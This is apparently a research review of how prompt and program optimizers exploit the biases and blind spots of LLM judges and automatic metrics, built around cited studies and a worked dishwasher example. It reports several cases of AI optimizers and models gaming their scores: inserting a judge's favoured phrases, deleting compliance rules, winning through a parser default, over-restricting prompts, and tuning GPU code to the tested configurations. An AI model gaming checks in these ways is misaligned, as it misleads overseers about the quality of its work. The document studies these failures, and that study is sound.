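To test the effect of tone, Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The rewrites changed about a third of the 2026 judges' verdicts, a slightly larger share than for GPT-4o. The 2026 judges had picked the better answer in 94 to 98% of the original pairs, so nearly every change was from right to wrong. Tone may not be the whole cause, because the better and worse answers in these pairs differed mainly in clarity, and an emotional rewrite can make a clear answer less clear.

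There is less direct evidence on confident or agreeable replies. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which judges favored agreeable answers, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing answer to a correct one. Confidence is hard to isolate because removing it from a reply often changes what the reply claims.

The dishwasher company's judge passed any reply with a section number, but citations can also count against a reply. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, adding an invented book, link or quotation to the better reply changed 26% to 35% of the 2026 judges' verdicts. The study also covers eight typed decision models, cheap judges that return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. A citation made these models less likely to choose the reply that contained it. For a typical model, a citation in the better reply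 lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%, and a citation in the worse reply raised it to 81%. Some of the invented sources were implausible, so distrusting them may have been sensible, and real citations might have had a different effect.

A judge may also reward particular words. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of prompt optimization for contract review and code assessment, using models from a family released in 2026. In one case, a pipeline and the human reviewer both flagged the same contract clause as invalid, though the pipeline gave a different, sound reason. The judge failed the pipeline's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

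An optimizer found the terms the judge preferred and put them at the start of every explanation. The share of explanations that passed then rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the pipeline became no more precise at finding defects. This was a single production case, and the test sets of this type had fewer than 20 cases each, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

People can also write text specifically to deceive a judge, but the preferences described here need no such intent.

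### The judge's own family and the order of replies

It is hard to tell whether a judge favors its own family's style, because answers from different model families differ in content as well as style. Dubois and colleagues gave the same answers to three judges. Mistral Large's answers had a win rate of 32.7% against GPT-4 Turbo's when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 45.5% when Mistral Large was. Only a few points of this 13-point gap seem to be specific to Mistral Large's own answers, because it also gave each of the three other models a win rate 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

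Soumik found that judges from 2025 didn't consistently favor their own model family when choosing between Gemini and Claude answers. Lukassen and colleagues left the text of the replies unchanged but labeled the worse one as the work of a strong current model and the better one as the work of a weak older model. The labels changed 10% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% to 6% for judges from 2026, but this test measures the effect of a model's reputation, not its style. How much current judges favor their own family remains uncertain. Such a bias could matter when one model does several jobs, as in the PrefPO experiments, where GPT-5 was both judge and optimizer.

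Position is easier to test, because it only requires swapping the replies. In the table, the excess falls from 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o to 6 or less for the judges of 2026. Norman and colleagues found more variation among their 21 judges. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first reply's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 (released in March 2026), and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, where replies in one position won 69% of the time.

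Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 0.125 in that study but almost none in Soumik's. Soumik used pairs of identical replies, which the judge could call a tie. A judge that recognizes identical texts may still favor one position when it must choose between different replies. Position bias can also return with cheaper judges. All eight typed decision models changed their verdicts when the replies swapped places, with an excess of 8 to 24. At the median, they cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges, so they are attractive for an optimizer that needs thousands of verdicts.

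A prompt can't exploit a judge's position bias by itself, because software decides which reply comes first. If the software chooses the order at random, the bias becomes noise. If it always puts the new prompt's replies in the favored position, the new prompt gets an advantage in every comparison, and the optimizer will keep replacing good prompts with worse ones.

### Missing a defect and misvaluing it

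Wahi's judge of code quality, which rated codebases from 1 to 5, made errors that go beyond presentation. One backend service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. A user-interface component never closed the event subscriptions it opened, which also wastes memory. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the expert 2.

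The third codebase was a library with production passwords written into the code. It also caught and discarded every error without reporting it. The judge gave the library a 4 and praised its error handling as defensive. The judge had described the relevant code but counted a defect as a merit. Wahi calls this misvaluation and argues that telling the judge to pay closer attention won't correct it.

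If a judge misses a defect, causing it doesn't raise a prompt's score, so the optimizer doesn't select for it directly. The defect may still spread if it accompanies something that scores well. But if the judge gives credit for the defect, each additional instance can raise the score, and the optimizer favors prompts whose code hides its failures.

A judge can also detect two faults and give too much weight to the minor one. In one of Wahi's contract cases, a clause contained a stray semicolon and an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal. The pipeline flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon.

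How often judges miss defects depends heavily on the setting. Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning in the better of two answers, leaving the judge a sound answer to compare it with, and counted how often the judge kept its verdict. Adjusted for chance, the rate was 35 per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1 for GPT-4o and 2 to 10 for the judges of 2026.

Zhou had three models judge answers to school arithmetic problems, one at a time, without seeing the correct result. The answers came from Qwen3 4B, in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy near 20%. Qwen3 4B accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of them, and Gemma 3 12B accepted 76%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. They did so 44% of the time, so their mistakes overlapped substantially. These are small models,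 and a stronger judge would solve most such problems itself.

### Why a small consistent bias can matter more than a large random error

Suppose the dishwasher company can choose between two judges. The erratic judge's scores are right on average, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The steady judge is exact, except that it adds 0.05 to any reply with bullet points. The optimizer is comparing two prompts. Technicians would give replies from the first prompt an average score of 0.72 and replies from the second, which asks for bullet points, an average of 0.70.

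The erratic judge ranks the better prompt first about 71% of the time with 60 questions and 96% of the time with 600. The steady judge scores the better prompt 0.72 and the worse one 0.75, so it chooses the worse one every time. The difference grows over a long search because the erratic judge's mistakes favor different features in different rounds, while the steady judge favors bullet points in every round.

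A check on individual replies would still favor the steady judge, whose marks are never more than 0.05 from the technicians'. Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal the problem either. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, the two judges with the strongest position bias, had test–retest reliability above 0.95, which means they repeated their verdicts, including the biased ones, almost perfectly.

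In Zhou's experiments, a consistent error grew under optimization, although the optimization changed a model's weights and not its prompt. Qwen3 4B generated answers, judged them itself and trained on its own judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The acceptance rate did not inflate when the reward came from comparing answers with the correct result. The wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average than those accepted before, so a correction for length would not have caught them.

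## How a judge's preferences get written into the prompt

In Zhou's experiments, training carried a judge's errors into a model's weights. A prompt optimizer leaves the weights unchanged and instead writes the judge's preference into the prompt as a sentence, which then affects later outputs.

### From a verdict to a standing instruction

Suppose the dishwasher company's judge adds 0.05 to the score of any reply with numbered steps, whether or not the question calls for them. Under the current prompt, one reply in five has them. In a batch of three replies, the judge scores the one with numbered steps slightly higher and writes of another that "a numbered list would be easier to follow". The optimizer model receives the scores and the critique and adds "Give every answer as numbered steps" to the prompt. The pipeline then uses numbered steps in every reply. Four replies in five gain the bonus,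 so the average score rises by 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.04. If the gain shows up on the 60 selection questions, the software keeps the new line.

The score gained this way equals the bonus times the share of replies that lacked the feature. For a given bonus, a search therefore gains most from features that the starting prompt rarely produced. Anyone who checked the judge on replies from that prompt will have seen few examples of these features.

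The critique concerned one reply, but the instruction applies to all of them, including the reply to a customer who asks whether the machine fits under a counter. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi writes that misleading feedback may spoil one answer when only that answer is being refined, whereas a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. A team can read the prompt, compare it with the previous version and restore that version if needed, but reading a new line doesn't reveal how much it will change the outputs.

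Any step on this route can fail. The optimizer model may misread the critique, noise may hide the gain, or the pipeline may not follow the new instruction. Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case of the last problem, in which an optimizer told a pipeline not to call file tools when it had none, but placed this instruction below an emphatic order to read a file. Two of the four stalled cases kept stalling. All four finished once a reworded version at the top of the section stated that it took priority.

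*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests the later steps without an optimizer. An instruction that strongly urged models to make an effort lengthened their essays by about 17 words on average, and a panel of judges tended to prefer longer essays. The instruction also improved the essays' rhetorical coherence, as rated by a separate language model, so the panel may have been responding partly to better writing.

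### What a score, a choice and a critique reveal

When the judge returns only a score, as in OPRO, the optimizer model has to infer what the judge rewarded. A pairwise choice carries at most one bit of information, so identifying which of 16 possible features explains a judge's choices takes at least four well-chosen comparisons, and more if the verdicts are noisy, while a single critique can name the feature.

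A search can also pick up a judge's preference that nobody has named. The optimizer is a language model and may propose headings, detail and numbered steps by default. If the judge scores these higher, the search can keep them even without written feedback.

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) measured how much written comments add in *Feedback Descent*, though their scorer was not a language-model judge. They had a language model design molecules, and software scored each one on how strongly it should bind to a protein and how much it resembled a drug. The model revised the best molecule so far using earlier comparisons. The table gives the average score over six proteins.

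| What the model learned about earlier molecules | Score |
|---|---|
| Which of the two was better, with written comments | 9.91 |
| Which of the two was better | 8.17 |
| Nothing | 8.13 |
| Which was better, with comments from other pairs | 7.81 |

The comments helped only when they were matched to the right pair, so their content mattered. The choice without comments added almost nothing on average. If a judge's comments work the same way, they will speed up a search for numbered steps as readily as a search for missing safety warnings.

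In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5-mini acted as the judge, comparing drawings of a unicorn, a robot, a mushroom and a skyline under instructions to favor one of five styles, such as ink wash or stained glass. After five rounds of choices and comments, drawings of the same object looked different depending on the style the judge favored. Lee and colleagues then started from the best drawings a model had made using the judge's full rubric. Five rounds of feedback produced drawings that won at least half of the comparisons with direct attempts for every object and style, and all of them in 13 of the 20 combinations. The comments may have conveyed preferences that the rubric left out, or the extra attempts may have helped by themselves. The experiment shows that a judge's preferences readily pass into the work being revised. It is not an example of judge gaming, because the model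 was revising a drawing rather than a prompt and the experimenters had asked for these preferences.

Singhal and colleagues compared PrefPO, which uses pairwise choices, with TextGrad, which uses critiques of single outputs. Both optimizers rewrote 148 prompts that asked for texts meeting explicit conditions. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, looked for rewrites that gamed the conditions, such as one that replaced "at least 50" sentences with "exactly 65". It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. TextGrad's prompts grew to 14.7 times their original length on average, and PrefPO's to 4.7 times.

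The flagging judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than either rate alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare outputs more reliably than it can score them, which may lead to more cautious edits. But PrefPO's judge writes a critique too, and PrefPO revises only the losing prompt, so changes are less likely to accumulate. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

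Rejections can also reveal a judge's preferences to the optimizer. In Wahi's system, a second language model reviews each proposed edit before the software tries it. If the reviewer rejects the edit, the optimizer receives the objections and can try again, up to three times, with the earlier objections still in view. Wahi points out that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only fit the reviewer's preferences more closely. Wahi sees this as a risk in the design, but the field report gives no example of it.

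### A field report on contracts and code

In the field report, Wahi measured the contract and code pipelines on ten test suites. Each suite had 9 to 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. Every pipeline, judge and optimizer used models from one proprietary family. Each pass rate comes from a single run, although rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by no more than one case.

Wahi is the report's only author, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the systems are internal. Wahi recorded eleven kinds of failure as they turned up during other work, including a parser error that let a broken prompt win. The report can therefore show that a failure occurred, but not how common it is.

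The optimizer that copied its judge's preferred terms worked on test suites of contract clauses. For each clause, a human reviewer had decided whether it broke the rules, marked the offending passage and written down the reasons. Code compared the pipeline's decision and marked passage with the reviewer's, and a judge decided whether the pipeline's reasons were equivalent to the reviewer's. The optimizer's new prompt put the judge's terms in a fixed preamble to every explanation, which raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The pipeline's precision in finding defects did not change, though Wahi gives no figure for it.

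This is judge gaming, because the gain came from the judge's error. A judge that compared the reasons would have given no credit for the preamble. But the same kind of judge had failed a sound explanation for lacking a standard phrase, so the original 23.1% may have been too low, and the higher figure isn't necessarily less accurate. Wahi calls the gain entirely lexical but reports no human grading of the explanations before and after the change.

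The 23.1% and 80.0% rates probably come from different sets of cases or from several suites combined. A single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both rates, and none of the ten suites is a size that allows both.

It is unclear how the optimizer found the terms. Wahi writes in one place that the optimizer observed the judge's preference for them, and in another that nothing in the history of edits pointed to that preference. In the system the report describes, one model diagnoses the failed cases, with their verdicts, and a second model writes the edit. The verdicts could have revealed the preference, or the second model could have hit on the terms by itself and the optimizer kept them because they scored well.

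### When the label is wrong

Wahi's second case also ended with a higher score, but the error came from the labels rather than the judge. Software converted the reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string in each record. If the string was missing, the software labeled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses required by the law of its jurisdiction, but the software labeled it compliant. The pipeline correctly reported the omission, and the judge, applying the label, marked the report as a false alarm. To remove the false alarm, the optimizer deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, so the pipeline no longer made that check.

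A flawless judge would have helped in the vocabulary case but not in the tax case. In the vocabulary case, it would ignore the preamble, and the gain would disappear. In the tax case, a flawless judge with the same label would still count the correct report as an error, so deleting the rules could still raise the prompt's score. Correcting the label would have helped.

Wrong labels don't always do this much damage. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave an optimizer wrong answers to its training questions. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with made-up operators, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role. They ran each setting 30 times when the optimizer adopted every new prompt, and 5 times when a new prompt had to do better on a validation set.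 The wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three tasks, even the science questions, where the wrong answer was always the next option in the list, a pattern that an instruction could have stated.

Melcer and colleagues think that optimizers mostly write advice about format and general approach, such as reasoning step by step or not concluding "unknown", and rarely include anything learned from a particular question. Such advice helps whatever the training answers are. The tests were likely to detect a large effect in the settings with 30 runs, but unlikely to in those with 5. In an exploratory test, putting wrong answers in both the training and validation sets lowered accuracy on the arithmetic task, though the result was barely statistically significant. That fits the tax case, where the score used to choose which edits to keep also relied on the false label.

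The tax case also differed in its starting prompt, which already contained correct rules, so a false label could make deleting them look like an improvement. Melcer and colleagues started from a one-line instruction to answer the question, which contained little of value to delete. If their explanation is right and optimizers mostly write about format and manner, then optimizing against a judge mostly adds instructions about features that judges tend to overrate.

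### Two judges of Swiss law exams

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled test of how a judge shapes a prompt. It used LEXam, a benchmark of questions in German and English from Swiss university law exams. A judge scores each free-text answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. The optimization started from LEXam's hand-written prompt, which is modeled on the guidance law students get.

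The two judges were Qwen3-32B, which is relatively lenient, and DeepSeek-V3, which is stricter. On answers from the original prompt, the lenient judge's average score was 1 to 6 points higher out of 100, depending on which of four models wrote the answers (Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b).

The optimizer was a version of ProTeGi that kept only one prompt from each round to the next. ProTeGi normally learns from wrong answers, but these answers were scored rather than marked right or wrong, so Elganayni and colleagues collected the ones that scored lower than those from the original prompt. The model that answered the questions also identified what had gone wrong in these answers and rewrote its own prompt. Each search ran for six rounds, with 60 questions for finding faults and 240 for choosing between prompts. Both judges then scored answers to 2,541 other questions.

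| Model answering | Strict judge: original prompt | Strict judge: tuned to strict | Strict judge: tuned to lenient | Lenient judge: original prompt | Lenient judge: tuned to strict | Lenient judge: tuned to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
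| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

Every tuned prompt scored higher than the original with both judges. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained 3.5 to 12.1 points with the strict one, while prompts tuned to the strict judge gained 1.0 to 5.8 points with the lenient one. Because one judge's scores may rise more than the other's for the same improvement, it is cleaner to compare the prompts under the same judge. Under the strict judge, the prompts tuned to the lenient judge were clearly ahead for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-235B, and within a point of the prompts tuned to the strict judge for the other two models. Under the lenient judge, they were ahead for all four models, though by only a point for Qwen3-235B.

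Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of fault each judge tended to find. The strict judge penalized answers for including things they shouldn't have, so its prompts accumulated prohibitions, such as an instruction to cite only what the question cites, and details of particular cases, such as how to treat the taxation of general partnerships. The lenient judge criticized omissions more, and its prompts offered structures that suit many questions. The prompt for gpt-oss-120b lays out an overview, key questions, legal basis, theoretical background, analysis and conclusion, and lets the model leave out sections it doesn't need. This general advice should help with any examiner, whereas a rule drawn from one tax question is useful for few other questions.

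The difference has to come from which answers each judge marked down, or from what it wrote about them, because leniency alone, as a constant bonus to every score, wouldn't change the ranking of prompts. The two judges also differ in size and maker, and the lenient one was also one of the models answering the questions. Preferences shared within the Qwen family might favor the prompts optimized against the lenient judge, although the gpt-oss models gained from that judge too.

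Some of the prompts don't fit this account neatly. The prompt tuned against the strict judge for gpt-oss-120b sorts questions into types and sets out a general four-part answer, much like the lenient-tuned prompts. It is also the only strict-tuned prompt that scored higher with the strict judge than its lenient-tuned counterpart did. The lenient-tuned prompt for Qwen3-32B contains narrow advice about notaries' duties and about combining copyright with data protection law. This suggests that a prompt's generality may matter more than which judge it was tuned against.

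There was also only one search for each combination of model and judge. The scores have standard errors of about half a point, but those reflect only the choice of questions. Another search with the same judge might have ended several points higher or lower. Elganayni and colleagues recommend optimizing against lenient judges, but single searches with only two judges are not enough evidence for that advice.

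Elganayni and colleagues also tuned one prompt for Qwen3-32B using the lowest score from a group of judges as the objective. The prompt's score rose 0.8 points on that measure and 1.0 with the lenient judge, but fell 0.8 with the strict one. They attribute the weak result to conflicting feedback, since some judges objected to omissions and others to additions.

### What the law scores can establish without a human marker

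Nobody outside the project marked the law answers. Elganayni and colleagues chose the ten questions whose scores had risen most, read the old and new answers, and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. They conclude that the gains came from more methodical legal reasoning. But the original answers to those ten questions were notably weak, and all the improved answers were longer. They also don't describe reading the answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

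Most of the gains carried over to the other judge, so the searches did more than exploit quirks peculiar to their own judges. They found something that both judges reward, which could be better legal reasoning, or it could be length, structure or a confident tone. Soumik's five judges differed in whether they rewarded filler, and neither of the law judges was among them, so how much length contributed here is unknown.

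The original prompt had an instruction to answer in the language of the question. In the prompt tuned for gpt-oss-20b with the lenient judge, the instruction is to write in German. If the model complied, it answered English questions in German, yet its scores rose on both English and German questions. The scores alone don't show whether this change would matter to users of the answers, such as a law school.

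### Other measurements before and after optimization

There is also some evidence that optimizing against a judge can improve measured correctness. Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on nine reasoning tasks with known answers. GPT-4o averaged 71% with a plain prompt from the benchmark. With prompts from PrefPO, it averaged 84% when the judge, GPT-5, chose between outputs without seeing the correct answers, and 88% when the judge saw them. A hand-written prompt with three worked examples reached 83%, so the gain over careful manual work was small. PrefPO also picks its final prompt by accuracy on a validation set when one exists, as it did for these tasks, so correct answers may have influenced the result even when the judge didn't see them.

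PrefPO did worse on tasks the judge had trouble with. On movie recommendations, its accuracy was 77% without labels and 86% with them. On a task about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, more training cases helped only when PrefPO also had the labels. Singhal and colleagues think the judge couldn't reliably tell which outputs were better. Accuracy on both tasks was still higher than with the plain prompt, so an unreliable judge reduced the gains but didn't eliminate them.

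*Textual User Taste* (2026) describes prompts that turn a person's history with a recommender system into a written profile. Over seven hand-written versions, judges' average scores rose from 7.70 to 8.57 out of 10 for factuality and from 6.46 to 7.98 for coherence. The longest prompt scored best on both, while a shorter one scored best on specificity. MIPROv2 and another DSPy optimizer later produced a prompt that was a third as long as the best hand-written one and averaged 80.2% across the measures. Optimizing against judges therefore doesn't always lengthen prompts, although it did with TextGrad. The judges' scores don't measure whether the people described would recognize themselves in the profiles.

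There is little controlled evidence on how a judge's preferences get written into the prompt. Elganayni and colleagues varied the judge and kept the rest of the search the same, but they used only two judges and no independent grader. Wahi had human decisions for comparison but no control run. Neither study reports how the average output length changed, and neither had readers blindly compare outputs from before and after the search. Singhal and colleagues asked 16 people to rate prompts, on a sample of ten tasks. The raters preferred PrefPO's prompts to TextGrad's, by 3.5 to 2.6 out of 6, but they agreed with each other only slightly and did not rate the texts that the prompts produced.

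## Prompts and programs that satisfy automatic checks without doing the task

An automatic metric isn't biased toward markdown or a cheerful tone, and it always gives the same output the same score. Its errors come from what it doesn't check. Passing a team's rule usually coincides with good work, but an optimizer can find outputs that pass without being good, or steer the pipeline away from good outputs that fail.

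### Correct quotations that fail an overlap test

In the contract tests of Wahi's field report, code compared the passage that a pipeline quoted with the one a human reviewer had marked. It used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of different words two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A quotation passed if J was at least 0.50. Pipelines, like human reviewers, often quoted only the operative sentence or replaced part of a long provision with an ellipsis. Human readers accepted such quotations, but J could fall below 0.50.

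The dishwasher manual shows how this happens. The reference passage might be "If the filter light flashes during a wash program and the machine stops, switch off the power before you remove the filter," which has 18 different words.

| Quotation | Shared words | Words in both together | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction, from "switch off" onward | 8 | 18 | 0.44 | Fails |
| Only the condition, up to "stops" | 12 | 18 | 0.67 | Passes |
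| The whole sentence, with "after" in place of "before" | 17 | 19 | 0.89 | Passes |
| The whole sentence plus 18 other words | 18 | 36 | 0.50 | Passes |

The short quotation that a customer needs fails, while a quotation without the instruction passes, and so does one that reverses it.

An optimizer given the first quotation's score of 0.44 would probably add the instruction "Quote the full sentence, including any condition." The pass rate would rise even though the pipeline finds the same passages. This is mostly harmless, since the longer quotation is also correct. The case in the last row is worse, because a pipeline that can't identify which of two neighboring sentences of similar length matters can quote both and pass either way. The instruction "Always quote the next sentence as well" would then raise the score by letting the pipeline avoid choosing between them, which is the task it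 was built to do.

### Narrowing a task to pass its checks

Conditions that code can check may seem too definite to game. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, asks for texts that meet such conditions, such as a minimum number of sentences or no commas. Singhal and colleagues compared PrefPO with TextGrad on IFEval-Hard, the 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. Both methods optimized each prompt separately for 15 rounds. The comparison then kept the first version that passed the automatic checks 20 times out of 20 or, if none did, the version that passed most often.

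Some of the new prompts became more reliable by being stricter than the task required. One asked for "exactly 65" sentences instead of "at least 50", and another banned words the task permitted. GPT-4.1 judged each prompt three times and flagged it if most of the judgments found restrictions that the conditions didn't require. The table includes a variant of PrefPO that told the optimizer model to change as little as possible.

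| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Length relative to original | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 | not reported |
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 | 75.7% |

The lengths are averages over all the prompts each method produced, so the final prompts may be longer or shorter. One example suggests that much of the added text did not improve the score. The task was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, ending with the line "Is there anything else I can help with?" TextGrad's prompt runs to 4,002 characters. It forbids apostrophes, and therefore contractions and possessives, and it tells the model to write "cafe" without an accent and to confirm the character code of the final question mark. PrefPO's prompt has 350 characters and the minimal variant's has 302, and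 all three prompts passed every run.

The hacking rates are less certain than the lengths, because no person checked GPT-4.1's labels. For example, one original prompt asks for startup ideas for developing regions and requests the answer in English. GPT-4.1 counted the request for English as a hack because no check concerned the language. It was also told to go through every line, and a prompt 15 times as long has many more lines to flag, rightly or wrongly. In addition, Singhal and colleagues were comparing their own method with a single competitor. The gap between 86% and 37% is probably too wide for these problems to explain entirely, but its true size is unknown.

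### When a safety margin is legitimate

Asking for 65 sentences when 50 are enough can be good prompt writing, because language models count badly. If a model's sentence count varies around the number requested with a standard deviation of 5, about half its texts fall short when the prompt asks for 50, about 2% when it asks for 60, and about 0.1% when it asks for 65. A user who really needs 50 sentences is better off asking for 60.

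A prompt that asks for 60 sentences has about a 63% chance of passing 20 independent runs in a row, and one that asks for 65 has a 97% chance. The selection rule therefore favors 65, even if the user would prefer the shorter text and accept an occasional failure.

Whether a margin is legitimate depends on what the user wants from the condition. If a text message can't exceed 300 characters, telling the model to stay under 250 prevents cut-off messages, and the team would want that instruction even if nobody were scoring the output. If the user asks for "at least 50 sentences" to get thorough coverage, 65 very short sentences meet the condition without covering the topic thoroughly. A margin can also leave less room for content, since a 300-word summary cut to 200 words to be safe loses a third of its space.

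GPT-4.1's rubric instead distinguished binding margins from suggested ones. In one worked example, a prompt suggests 950 to 1,100 words but keeps the actual requirement of at least 900. The rubric accepts that suggestion, although the prompt fails because of a different restriction. In another example, a prompt fails partly because it caps an advertisement at 150 words when the limit is 200. But that prompt asked for a template with eight blanks of up to five words each. Filling them in adds at most 40 words, so the cap keeps the finished advertisement under 200, which is the reason stated in the prompt. Under this rubric, GPT-4.1 probably flagged some sensible prompts. Determining how many of the flagged prompts did harm would require readers to judge the resulting texts.

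An instruction can be false and still help. Melcer and colleagues traced how one of their best prompts for logic puzzles about liars had developed. The model had answered "unknown" to all three parts of a puzzle, and the evaluator's feedback was that this had to score 0 regardless of partial progress. The optimizer turned this criticism into incorrect instructions, and the model then got more answers right, presumably because it gave up less often. But the same instructions could hurt performance on a puzzle that has no solution.

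### Requirements that the metric leaves out

A prompt often contains requirements that nobody scores, such as an output format or a rule about citations. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested what happens to these requirements when GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad optimize the prompt. They fixed their hypotheses and criteria in advance and used code to count violations. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the optimizers raised the share of exactly correct answers by 21 to 34 points, while citation validity on the same cases fell by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points.

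In an unplanned analysis, Han and Kim attributed the apparent tradeoff between accuracy and citations to the experiment's limit on response length. The optimized prompts made the model reason before it produced the required structured answer, and the experiment cut every response off at 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Between 13.9% and 47.0% of responses ended before any answer appeared. Among the responses that the software could read, the net loss was within 3 points of zero. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, no answers were missing, the loss shrank to less than 1 point, and accuracy rose further.

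The citations were barely worse. The prompts had broken a requirement about the form of the output, which the accuracy metric was too lenient to detect. Any software that needed the structured answer would have failed on a large share of cases, even though the optimizer reported a gain. The experiment also shows that violation counts can mislead, because the same count can come from bad citations or from a length limit.

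### A broken prompt that lowered the error

The code that reads a model's output is also part of the metric. In an early prototype, Wahi ran an optimizer on the prompt of a judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5. The proxy to minimize was the judge's mean absolute error, the average distance between its ratings and reference ratings.

The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose that lacked the rating fields, and the code that extracts the ratings silently substituted a 3 for each missing one. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the original judge had given mostly 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings. The software then selected the placeholder prompt as the winner.

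Five invented codebases show how a constant can beat a judge that has useful information.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | |
| Lenient judge | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Parser's default | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Lenient judge minus 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

The lenient judge rates codebases too generously but separates good ones from bad ones fairly well, while the default can't separate them at all. Mean error still ranks the default first because it penalizes generosity so heavily. Checking whether better codebases got higher ratings would have exposed this failure immediately, as would a parser that counted an unreadable response as the largest possible error.

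Wahi gives two accounts of how the empty prompt was discovered. One credits only a human audit, and the other lists the incident among 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed. Perhaps Wahi added the check afterwards. Scoring also failed on a sound edit, after which a pipeline returned its findings as a list instead of a single object. The classifications were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the new format, so either the run halted or the edit got a pass rate of 0% and was lost.

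### Programs tuned to the configurations that were tested

When a search rewrites program code instead of a prompt, it is easier to see exactly how a score went up. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up small programs for a graphics processor (GPU). The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography, and each search lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In every round, the model received the best program so far and its test results, then wrote a new version. Software ran the new version on three known configurations (combinations of settings such as problem size) and kept it if its speed score was higher. A wrong result on any of them meant a score of zero.

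After the last round, the software ran the winning program on a hidden configuration that differed in size, a setting or the distribution of the data. The task descriptions specified that programs should work with any settings they received.

Of 65 searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the starting one on the known configurations. On the hidden configuration, 37 of these were again correct and at least 5% faster, but the other 16 (30%) were not. The table sorts these 16 failures by cause and gives one example of each, with speeds relative to the starting program.

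| Cause | Programs | Known configurations | Hidden configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the known settings | 9 | 8.14 times as fast | 0.90 times |
| Error in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5 times | wrong result |
| Method suited only to the known data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| Hardware already at its limit | 2 | 1.26 times | 1.00 times |

The first example is a cryptographic task whose known configurations all used polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that degree, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes, and left a slow general path for everything else. The hidden configuration had degree 3. The program technically followed the task's rule against fixing such values in advance, because it read the degree at run time and then branched on it.

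Searching the code for such branches would not find every case. In another program, which contained no test for any particular setting, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine and doubled the speed on the known configurations. The hidden configuration used that routine many more times at once, which exhausted the processor's fast memory and slowed the program to a third of its original speed.

The measured speeds were all accurate, but the problem was the choice of configurations, so repeating the tests on the same three would have shown the same gains. The problem showed up on the hidden configuration because it differed in kind from those three. Held-out questions drawn from the same pool as the selection questions don't differ in this way.

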